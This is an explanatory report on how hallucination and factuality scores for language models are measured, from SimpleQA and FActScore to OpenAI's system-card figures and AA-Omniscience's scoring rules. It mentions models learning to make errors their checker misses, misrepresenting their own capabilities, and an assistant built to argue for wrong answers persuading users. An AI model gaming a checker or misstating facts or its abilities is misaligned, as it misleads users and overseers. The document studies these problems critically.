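# How far factuality scores for language models can be trusted in research, advice and decision-making

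## How factuality is measured and who relies on the result

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Developers and outside researchers publish figures for how often this happens, and people use those figures to choose between products and to decide how far to believe the models' answers. The figures vary widely, even for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document released with the model, reports that about 1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on open-ended prompts when it could browse the web, and that it gave wrong answers to 40% of short questions when it could not. OpenAI calls both numbers a hallucination rate.

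### True of the world, true to a source

The word "hallucination" is a poor guide to what a score measures because it covers failures of both factuality and faithfulness. A model's statement is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if a given source supports it, even if that source is wrong. For example, the sentence "Kenji Mori received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" is false because Michio Sugeno received it. But if a newsletter made that error (the newsletter and Mori are both invented here) and a model summarized it, the same sentence would be faithful to the newsletter. If the model silently corrected the name to Sugeno, the sentence would be true but unfaithful.

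The distinction between unsupported and false statements comes from research on automatic summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. Some of these additions were true. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. But over 90% of the material that systems added from outside the article was wrong, so "unsupported" was then a reasonable proxy for "false". It is a worse proxy for models with more factual knowledge. Many researchers now use "hallucination" more broadly, for any fluent statement that is factually wrong, whether or not there is a source document, as *A Unified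 Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts.

A model can be good at staying within a supplied document and bad at answering factual questions from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models on both in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus beat OpenAI's o3 on the document test, 62.1% to 36.2%, but o3 won the memory test, 57.1% to 30.6%. Anyone choosing between those two models needs to know which ability an advertised score measures.

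### Three procedures on one question

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. One of them, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", can show how the three common procedures work.

SimpleQA compares a model's short answer with a reference answer, which the evaluation treats as correct. For one question, the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno", which two people had to reach independently before the question could be included. Another language model grades the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Kenji Mori" is incorrect, and so is "Michio Sugeno, or possibly Kenji Mori", because a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted. Anything else in the reply affects the grade only if it conflicts with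 the reference answer.

That leaves out most of what people read from a chatbot, which comes in paragraphs. For long answers the usual procedure is to split the text into single claims and check each against evidence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, did this for biographies. Suppose a model writes that Sugeno, a Japanese engineer, received the 2010 award for work on fuzzy systems. That sentence yields perhaps five claims: the nationality, the profession, the award, the year and the reason for it. Human annotators or an automatic checker then look for each one in Wikipedia. For a reply *y*, the score is

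*f*(*y*) = (claims in *y* that the source supports) / (all claims in *y*),

and the model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it did not decline. If Wikipedia supports four of the five claims, the reply scores 0.8. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. It also ignores what a reply leaves out, so a single safe claim earns full marks. Strictly speaking, FActScore measures faithfulness to Wikipedia, with Wikipedia standing in for the world.

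In the remaining procedure the model receives a document along with the question, and the checker compares the reply with that document alone. This is how the document test on the FACTS leaderboard works, and it suits tasks such as summarizing a contract. Give the model the misprinted newsletter, and the verdicts on the two names swap:

| Reply | Compared with the reference answer | Claims checked against Wikipedia | Checked against the newsletter |
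|---|---|---|---|
| "Michio Sugeno" | correct | supported | unsupported |
| "Kenji Mori" | incorrect | unsupported | supported |
| "I don't know" | not attempted | outside the average | depends on the scoring rule |

### Where error enters

A factuality score depends heavily on which questions are asked. Wei and colleagues' question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong, so a model's error rate on SimpleQA is weak evidence of how often it errs on ordinary questions. In the biography test, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects went from well known to obscure. A question set can also overrepresent a topic by accident. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 of the SimpleQA questions, 2.7% of the set, asked when Colombian municipalities were founded.

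Reference answers are sometimes wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of their questions, and the checker marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Of these, 15 were the checker's mistakes and 13 were the third person's. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or references, such as two reputable sources that disagreed, so they estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty. Haas and colleagues later revised a reduced version of the set, dropping or correcting items with conflicting sources and accepting a range for numerical answers. The score of one unchanged model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 54.0 to 58.4, and the gaps between leading models are often no bigger than that.

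Splitting a long answer into claims requires a judgment that short answers don't require. "Sugeno received the award in 2010" could be one claim or two. This choice affects the error rate, since one error is 20% of five claims but 10% of ten. A model that pads its answers with safe, obvious statements will look more accurate per claim without being more reliable on the claims a reader cares about.

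Factuality scores also depend on the evidence used to check claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven counted as errors only after a reading of the entire Wikipedia page, often because the page lacked a fact it should have contained if the claim were true. One of these claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which may well be true even though the page did not mention it. In another case, Wikipedia contradicted itself.

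The checker can misjudge a good reply even when it has good evidence. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's checker was inconsistent in grading replies that gave the right answer and then added correct detail. The scoring rule may also count an abstention as a failure, count it as neutral or leave it out of the denominator, and this choice alone can change which model ranks first.

### Repeatable and still wrong

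Two properties of a measurement help to sort these errors. Measurement reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a personality trait directly and so need evidence that a questionnaire measures it. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers tend to skip gathering such evidence and report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

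A factuality score can be made more reliable mostly by asking more questions. With 4,326 questions, the sampling margin on a 40% error rate is about 1.5 percentage points either way, or slightly more because many of the questions are about Colombian towns and so are not fully independent. It is harder to establish what such a score implies about a three-page answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. The biography test gives some reason for doubt, since the later parts of each text contained more errors than the early parts, a pattern that short answers are too brief to show.

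Word-overlap scores are perfectly repeatable but measure the wrong thing. ROUGE-L, for example, compares an answer with a reference by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, skipping any words in between. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list several research papers that counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored below 0.3 or 0.5. Either threshold can reject a correct answer. If the reference is the name Michio Sugeno and a 20-word reply correctly names him, two of the reply's 20 words match (precision 0.1) and both words of the reference appear (recall 1), so the combined score is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 0.18. High overlap doesn't show that an answer is correct either. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination to Truth* that nearly all the words still match after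 one name in a long sentence is changed.

A capable language model used in place of the formula still needs a criterion for what counts as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues set out two possible criteria. Under faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is untrue. The two criteria give different verdicts when a correct answer adds a true detail that the short reference lacks. The team then had language models grade 900 answers that a human annotator had already labeled for factual correctness. The annotator passed 147 of the 300 answers by the small model Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4, with instructions based on faithfulness, flagged 144 of those 147, along with every answer the annotator had failed.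 With instructions based on factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 28 even with the faithfulness instructions, and the study does not establish why.

Consistent results can still be wrong. A checker that flags 297 out of 300 answers will give nearly the same result on every run, but it would report a hallucination rate of 99% where the human annotator found 51%. Human raters can also agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing if they all apply the faithfulness criterion to a test of factual correctness.

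### Who acts on the figures

Many people could act on these numbers. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 1 billion in August 2026. The leading uses were practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, and outside work the largest category of messages was "asking", or requests for information or clarification. The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but understates business use because it covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) cites an OpenAI count of more than 40 million people a day consulting ChatGPT about health.

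Few of these people will have read a system card. An error rate more likely reaches them through an advertisement, a news story or their employer's choice of software, and they need it for different decisions. A researcher choosing a tool for literature searches wants to know how often its citations are wrong. *Nature* reported a rate of 39% for GPT-5 without internet access, in a passage that appears in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. The researcher could not have learned this from a general hallucination rate. A patient has to decide whether an answer can replace a call to a doctor, and a lawyer has to decide whether to open every case the tool has cited. A procurement officer chooses for everyone else in the organization and may also set the rule for how much staff must check.

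An incorrect error rate affects how a person treats every answer, because it determines how much they check. Roughly, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* is the harm from acting on a wrong one, and *c* is the effort of a check that would catch it. As an invented example, suppose a researcher needs five minutes to check a citation and two hours to repair the damage from a bad one. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 4% of citations are wrong. A researcher who believes a published rate of 1% would reasonably skip the checks. If the true rate is 10%, 200 unchecked citations would include 20 bad ones and take 40 hours to repair, while checking all 200 would have taken about 17 hours. Overstating the rate also does harm, because it can lead the researcher to spend those 17 hours checking when the true rate is 1% and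 the checks save only four hours of repairs.

The same misstatement has different consequences for the others. For the lawyer, *L* can include a court's sanction, and no published error rate is low enough to justify skipping the check. The patient may have no easy way to check. The procurement officer's mistake affects the whole staff.

All this assumes that people respond to stated accuracy, and the evidence suggests that they do, to a degree. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system described as more accurate, including the large randomized experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). In an experiment on spotting computer-generated faces, *The Value of AI Guidance in Human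 Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants agreed more often with a system that was right 60% of the time when they were told it was right 90% of the time. The effect was modest, and participants still agreed more with the system that really was 90% accurate, even when told its accuracy was 60%, so they were picking up something from the answers themselves.

Chatbot users may have less information to go on, and they seldom look for more. In a user study of systems that cite their sources, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform, and mostly reported high satisfaction. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference, in its baseline condition, between how much participants checked a model's right answers and its wrong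 ones. When the display marked how uncertain the model was about each stated relation, participants searched the web in 16% of cases where the model was right and 34% where it was wrong. A single published error rate can lead people to check more or less overall, but it cannot help them choose which answers to check.

Experience may not correct a misleading factuality score unless users find out which answers were right. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer or for the wrong one. When the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants came to follow the consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and the consistently misleading one 21%. Without that feedback, the misleading assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better. A patient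 rarely learns the correct answer at the end of a conversation, and a lawyer may learn it only when opposing counsel looks up the case.

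## OpenAI's published hallucination rates for ChatGPT

The 1% and 40% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking both come from benchmark questions. The same system card also has figures for conversations like the ones people actually have with ChatGPT, which is closer to what a user wants to know. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer them with web browsing available. A checker, itself a language model with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI then calculated a claim-level rate, the share of claims with an error of either kind, and a response-level rate, the share of answers with at least one major error. The results are in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

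| Model | Wrong claims (minor or major) | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The top row shows the most favorable rate, but most ChatGPT answers in August 2025 came from a different model, gpt-5-main, which made a major error in about one answer in nine. OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the fast model that handles most questions, while an automatic router sends harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. Users who hit their usage limit got smaller "mini" versions, which the chart leaves out.

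### From wrong claims to wrong answers

The 4.5% and 4.8% in the top row can't be compared directly, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate leaves them out. The share of answers with any error may be much higher than the one in twenty a reader could infer from these figures. OpenAI did not publish that share, but the other figures give a range for it. If 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5% of an average answer's claims, the answer has about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 are wrong. So between 4.8% and 34% of answers contain an error, and the share would be 34% if no answer had more than one. The card also doesn't define "minor", and a date that is off by one day may be minor in a chat about a film but serious in one about a filing deadline.

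A claim-level rate can be turned into an answer-level rate if errors are independent. If each claim is wrong with probability *p* and an answer contains *n* claims, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an answer makes eight claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. This rises to 18% with 20 claims and 63% with 100. OpenAI warns in the instructions for its benchmark checker that a response may contain up to 100 separate claims.

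In practice, errors cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get every claim in a biography wrong, while its other answers are fine. If each answer contains eight claims and 1% of claims are wrong, the share of answers with an error can be anywhere from 1%, if those answers are wrong throughout, to 8%, if every error falls in a different answer. Someone who acts on whole answers therefore needs to know the percentage of answers that contain an error.

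### One model, many error rates

OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on public question sets, including the FActScore biographies and LongFact. A language model wrote the LongFact questions, which ask for detailed answers about a concept or a specific object, such as a person or place. The figures below come from the system card and two of its charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. A dash means OpenAI gave no figure.

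| Test of gpt-5-thinking | Share of | With browsing | Without browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | claims | 4.5% | – |
| LongFact, concepts | claims | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | claims | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore biographies | claims | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| SimpleQA | questions | – | 40% |

Browsing explains part of the spread. Without it, the error rate nearly quadruples on biographies but rises much less on general concepts, probably because a model is more likely to have learned a widely discussed concept than the details of one person's career.

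The jump to 40% on SimpleQA has more to do with the questions and the denominator. In a biography, the model can stick to facts it knows, but each SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, and the test's writers chose difficult questions. The 40% is a share of all questions. The model answered another 55% correctly, so it declined only about 5%.

When the model could browse, 4.5% of its claims in real conversations were hallucinated, compared with 1% or less on LongFact and FActScore. Real prompts may be harder, or the checkers may differ in strictness. OpenAI published the grading instructions for the public question sets but not for the ChatGPT conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

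The published instructions are fairly lenient. The o3 model lists the claims relevant to the prompt, and OpenAI passes them in batches of ten to another instance of o3. This second instance may run up to three web searches per claim and marks each one true, false or unsure. It is told not to count an error if the evidence contradicts the claim as extracted but not the original response. OpenAI does not explain how "unsure" verdicts affect the rate. If they count as non-errors, a false statement about an obscure person can go uncounted when three searches neither confirm nor refute it. The original FActScore method would count the same statement as unsupported.

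The choice of test can also change which model looks better. On ChatGPT conversations with browsing, o3 and GPT-4o had nearly equal hallucination rates, at 12.7% and 12.9%. On biographies without browsing, 24.2% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's. The first comparison would have misled a developer building a product without web search.

### What 75% agreement supports

All the ChatGPT traffic figures depend on the checker. To validate it, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the checker had extracted. They agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the checker tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible, because a model that searches the web for every claim may well catch mistakes that a person misses. If so, disagreement with people is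 weak evidence against the checker.

Still, 75% agreement is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 4.5%. Suppose the validation had used 1,000 randomly chosen claims by gpt-5-thinking. The checker would have flagged about 45 of them, and the people would have disagreed with it on 250. Even if those disagreements included all 45 flagged claims, at least 205 would be claims that the checker passed and the people rejected. In most disagreements, then, people would have reported an error where the checker did not, which is the reverse of the pattern OpenAI describes. If the checker was right about its 45 and the people were right about only 20 of the 205, the true error rate would be 6.5%.

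OpenAI's description makes more sense if the validation set contained an unusually large share of flagged or difficult claims. That would be a reasonable way to test a checker, but then 75% would not be its rate of agreement with people on ordinary traffic, which could be much higher. OpenAI did not disclose how many claims it used, how it chose them, or in how many of the disagreements only the checker had flagged the claim. It also did not say who the people were, whether they could search the web, or whether the staff who reviewed the disagreements knew which verdict was the checker's. A reader could correct the published hallucination rate using the checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate, but OpenAI gave neither.

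The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's claim-level rate in the traffic figures was 65% lower than o3's. If the checker misses half of each model's errors and raises no false alarms, the true rates are 9.0% and 25.4%, and the reduction is still 65%. False alarms would change the ratio, but not necessarily which model has the lower rate. If 3 percentage points of each rate were false alarms, the rates would fall to 1.5% and 9.7%, and the reduction would be about 85%.

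The comparison could mislead if the checker catches a larger share of one model's errors than of the other's. Suppose it catches 80% of o3's errors but only 40% of gpt-5-thinking's, perhaps because the newer model's mistakes are more plausible. The true rates would then be about 15.9% and 11.3%, a reduction of only 29%. Assuming no false alarms, the checker would have to catch nearly three times the share of o3's errors to reverse the order, which seems unlikely. There is also some evidence against one possible bias, that a model grades its own answers leniently. On the public question sets, o3 was the grader, and it still found more than five times as many errors in its own answers as in gpt-5-thinking's.

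A model rewarded using a checker's verdicts can also learn to make the kinds of errors the checker misses. The card states that OpenAI used scores for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user, as a reward in training, but not whether it used the factuality checker's verdicts in the same way. If it did, the errors the checker misses would matter more for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the 65% figure would be less trustworthy.

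### The same model four months later

OpenAI repeated the traffic test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) again gives the share of claims with a factual error and the share of answers with at least one major error. It reports that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims contained a factual error in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news.

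In August, the older model, GPT-5 Thinking, had errors in 4.5% of its claims and a major error in 4.8% of its answers. In December the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%, according to Aigazine, an AI news site that reported the card's results. Because one rate fell and the other rose, the change is hard to explain as an improvement or a decline in the model. OpenAI warns that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models, so the model may have changed somewhat. The prompts, the checker or the length of the answers may have changed too. OpenAI may also have stopped counting minor errors in the claim rate, since the December description mentions only "a factual error" where the August one had "minor or major errors". Anyone who compared the August 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would see an 82% reduction, but the December test shows a drop from 1.1% to 0.8%, or 27%.

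OpenAI's two descriptions of GPT-5.2 also show how much wording can affect a reader's impression. In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. In the system card, it described GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. These can both be true because the 30% is a relative figure. By Aigazine's figures, the share of answers with a major error fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 5.8%, a relative drop of 34% but only three fewer such answers per hundred. The relative drop also depends on the baseline, and is 21% when measured against GPT-5 Thinking, which had done better than GPT-5.1 Thinking.

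### Relative reductions without a base rate

By May 2026, OpenAI was advertising accuracy gains for ChatGPT's default model without giving error rates. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI gave no sample sizes and did not describe the checker used to identify errors.

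A patient can't tell from the first figure, a 52.5% reduction, whether the new model is safe to rely on for medical questions. The share of claims that are wrong could have fallen from 2% to 0.95%, or from 20% to 9.5%. With eight independent claims per answer, about 7% of answers would still contain an error in the first case and about 55% in the second. To apply the rule for when to check an answer, *p* × *L* > *c*, the patient needs the actual chance of an error, which can't be calculated from a relative reduction alone. The patient can conclude only that the new model probably does better than the old one on OpenAI's test.

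The 52.5% drop in hallucinated claims may be a drop in the number of false claims rather than in the share of claims that are false. The same announcement promotes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter and less wordy. If an answer contains 30% fewer claims, it will contain 30% fewer false ones at an unchanged error rate. In that case, a 52.5% drop in the number of false claims would be a drop of about 32% in the error rate. Users would still see fewer false statements, but the reliability of each claim would have improved less than the 52.5% figure implies.

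The 37.3% figure may also partly reflect how the test conversations were selected. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, their errors are unrelated, and both are tested only on questions the first model got wrong. If the first model repeats its mistakes, its error rate will be 100% and the second model's will be 10%. This would look like a 90% reduction, even though the models are equally accurate. The real effect would be smaller, since a model's answers vary and newer models share many of their predecessors' weaknesses. OpenAI did not specify which model's answers users had flagged. If most were from GPT-5.3 Instant, some of the improvement comes from the selection.

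### From typical conversations to flagged ones

Two later system cards tested hallucination only on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used conversations flagged by users of earlier models, and measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used the same two measures and reported substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings.

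This test is useful for developers because it concentrates on the cases where models fail, but it does not measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production. The GPT-5.6 card also reports a simulation on approximately representative ChatGPT traffic, in which the new model rewrites the last reply of past conversations and an automatic judge looks for misaligned behavior, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low but adds that the judge is known to be less precise for this category. An honest mistake about a tax deadline might not count as a fabrication, so this rate is no substitute for the claim-level and answer-level rates of 2025.

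OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures false claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, such as having access to a tool it lacks, rather than the share of all its statements that are false. The scores appear under "Alignment" in the results table, and the announcement's text on alignment describes a "capability-hallucination" evaluation of misleading claims of this kind. OpenAI also writes there that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which is close to the 2.9-fold difference between the two scores. If the benchmark does measure such claims, the 4.2% is not comparable with the 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking a year earlier and has little bearing on whether Astra gets a drug dose right.

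That number was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, September 3, while GPT-5.6 Sol's changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both had returned to their original values by the following evening. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size could be as large as Astra's 4.2% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of test items, so readers can't work out how much of the change could be due to chance.

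In a note under the launch tables, OpenAI says that each score is the highest the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and that its research environment may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. Someone using a faster setting may therefore get less accurate answers than the table suggests.

OpenAI handled another changed score more openly. At launch, it reported a score of 63.4% for Astra on HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians. On September 22, it revised Astra's HealthBench values in the system card because the earlier runs had been misconfigured, and the score there is now 64.7%. The correction is small, but it widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. OpenAI recorded the revision in the card's dated change log but didn't include the old values or explain what had been misconfigured. A hospital that had saved the launch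 table would have to find the card, notice the log and compare the numbers to learn that its copy was out of date.

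## AA-Omniscience and FACTS: how the scoring rule decides the ranking

OpenAI's published hallucination rates for ChatGPT are hard to compare because the prompts, the checker and the denominator keep changing. Public leaderboards solve part of this problem by giving every model the same questions and checker. Their publishers still have to decide how to score "I don't know" relative to a wrong answer, and that decision can change which model comes first.

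### Three scores from one set of answers

AA-Omniscience tests models' factual knowledge without web access or other tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

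Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three published scores are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

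net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A reader who sees a rate of 85% will probably take it to mean that 85% of the model's answers are false, which can be very far from the truth. Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions:

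| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 80, 17, 3 | 20, 16, 64 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| Net score | 63 | 4 |
| Hallucination rate | 17/20 = 85% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | 17/97 = 17.5% | 16/36 = 44% |

X has a much higher hallucination rate, but its answers are far more likely to be right. The two models give almost the same number of wrong answers. If X learned the three facts it now declines to state, its hallucination rate would rise from 85% to 100% with no additional errors.

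The launch results were similar. Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, which Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described as less than a third of the 81% rate for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, against 39% for GPT-5. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving partially correct answers aside, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, as were 56% of GPT-5's, so someone acting on an answer from either model would have run about the same risk of being wrong.

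Haiku's real advantage was that it declined to answer far more often. This is useful in a product that can pass declined questions to a search engine, and Jackson and colleagues recommend models like Haiku for that use. The hallucination rate helps people design such products, but it is a poor guide to how far to believe an answer.

### A different leader on each score

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of about 86%. The education company DeepLearning.AI headlined its article about the model *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. GPT-5.5's net score was 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. Roughly 39% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong, which is a bad error rate but less than half of what a reader might infer from the 86% figure.

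Very small models can have extremely low hallucination rates. The table below shows the leaders on Artificial Analysis' original questions in the autumn of 2026 (*AA-Omniscience*) and on the revised set that replaced them in October (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

| Score | Original questions | Revised questions (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |
| Highest accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |
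| Lowest hallucination rate | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

MiniCPM5-1B is tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size, so MiniCPM5-1B probably got its 1% by declining to answer nearly every question. On the revised questions, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes right behind the two Gemini models at 8%.

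Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score, but it would look unreliable in a ranking by hallucination rate. It got 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the wrong answers as a share of the 21% it didn't get right, which is about 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. But it isn't among the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so it got at most about 66% right. The better choice between the two depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

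### What each score rewards

Suppose a model's answer has probability *q* of being right. If only accuracy counts, guessing scores *q* on average and declining scores 0, so the model should always guess. The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness, since a model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. Under the net score, a guess scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 50%.

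The net score is the most sensible of the three. Oddly, though, a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch, because only three scored above zero. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. That would make declining everything less competitive, but it would also reward guessing at any confidence above one third.

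Artificial Analysis does not use the net score in its Intelligence Index, the composite by which it ranks models overall. According to the index's methodology page, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a strong model, this combination can penalize knowledge. Take 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined, which is close to Claude Fable 5.2's result. They contribute

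10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points.

If the model then learned the answer to one of the nine questions it had declined, the contribution would be

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 points.

The model answers more questions correctly and still makes 12 errors, but its contribution to the index falls slightly. This happens because each new correct answer shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises the rate.

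### The argument that scoring teaches models to guess

Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. If those scores reward guessing, developers will tend to end up with models that guess. This is the central claim of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which has strongly influenced the design of factuality tests, including AA-Omniscience.

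The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that a model's error rate on such facts at this stage will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

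Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Errors are not inevitable, since a program that had a fixed list of answers and declined all other questions would never hallucinate. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey gave "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The paper argues that adding a separate hallucination test won't help much if developers still care most about the other scores.

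The proposed remedy is to state the cost of an error in the question itself. A model would read that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess then has a positive expected score when

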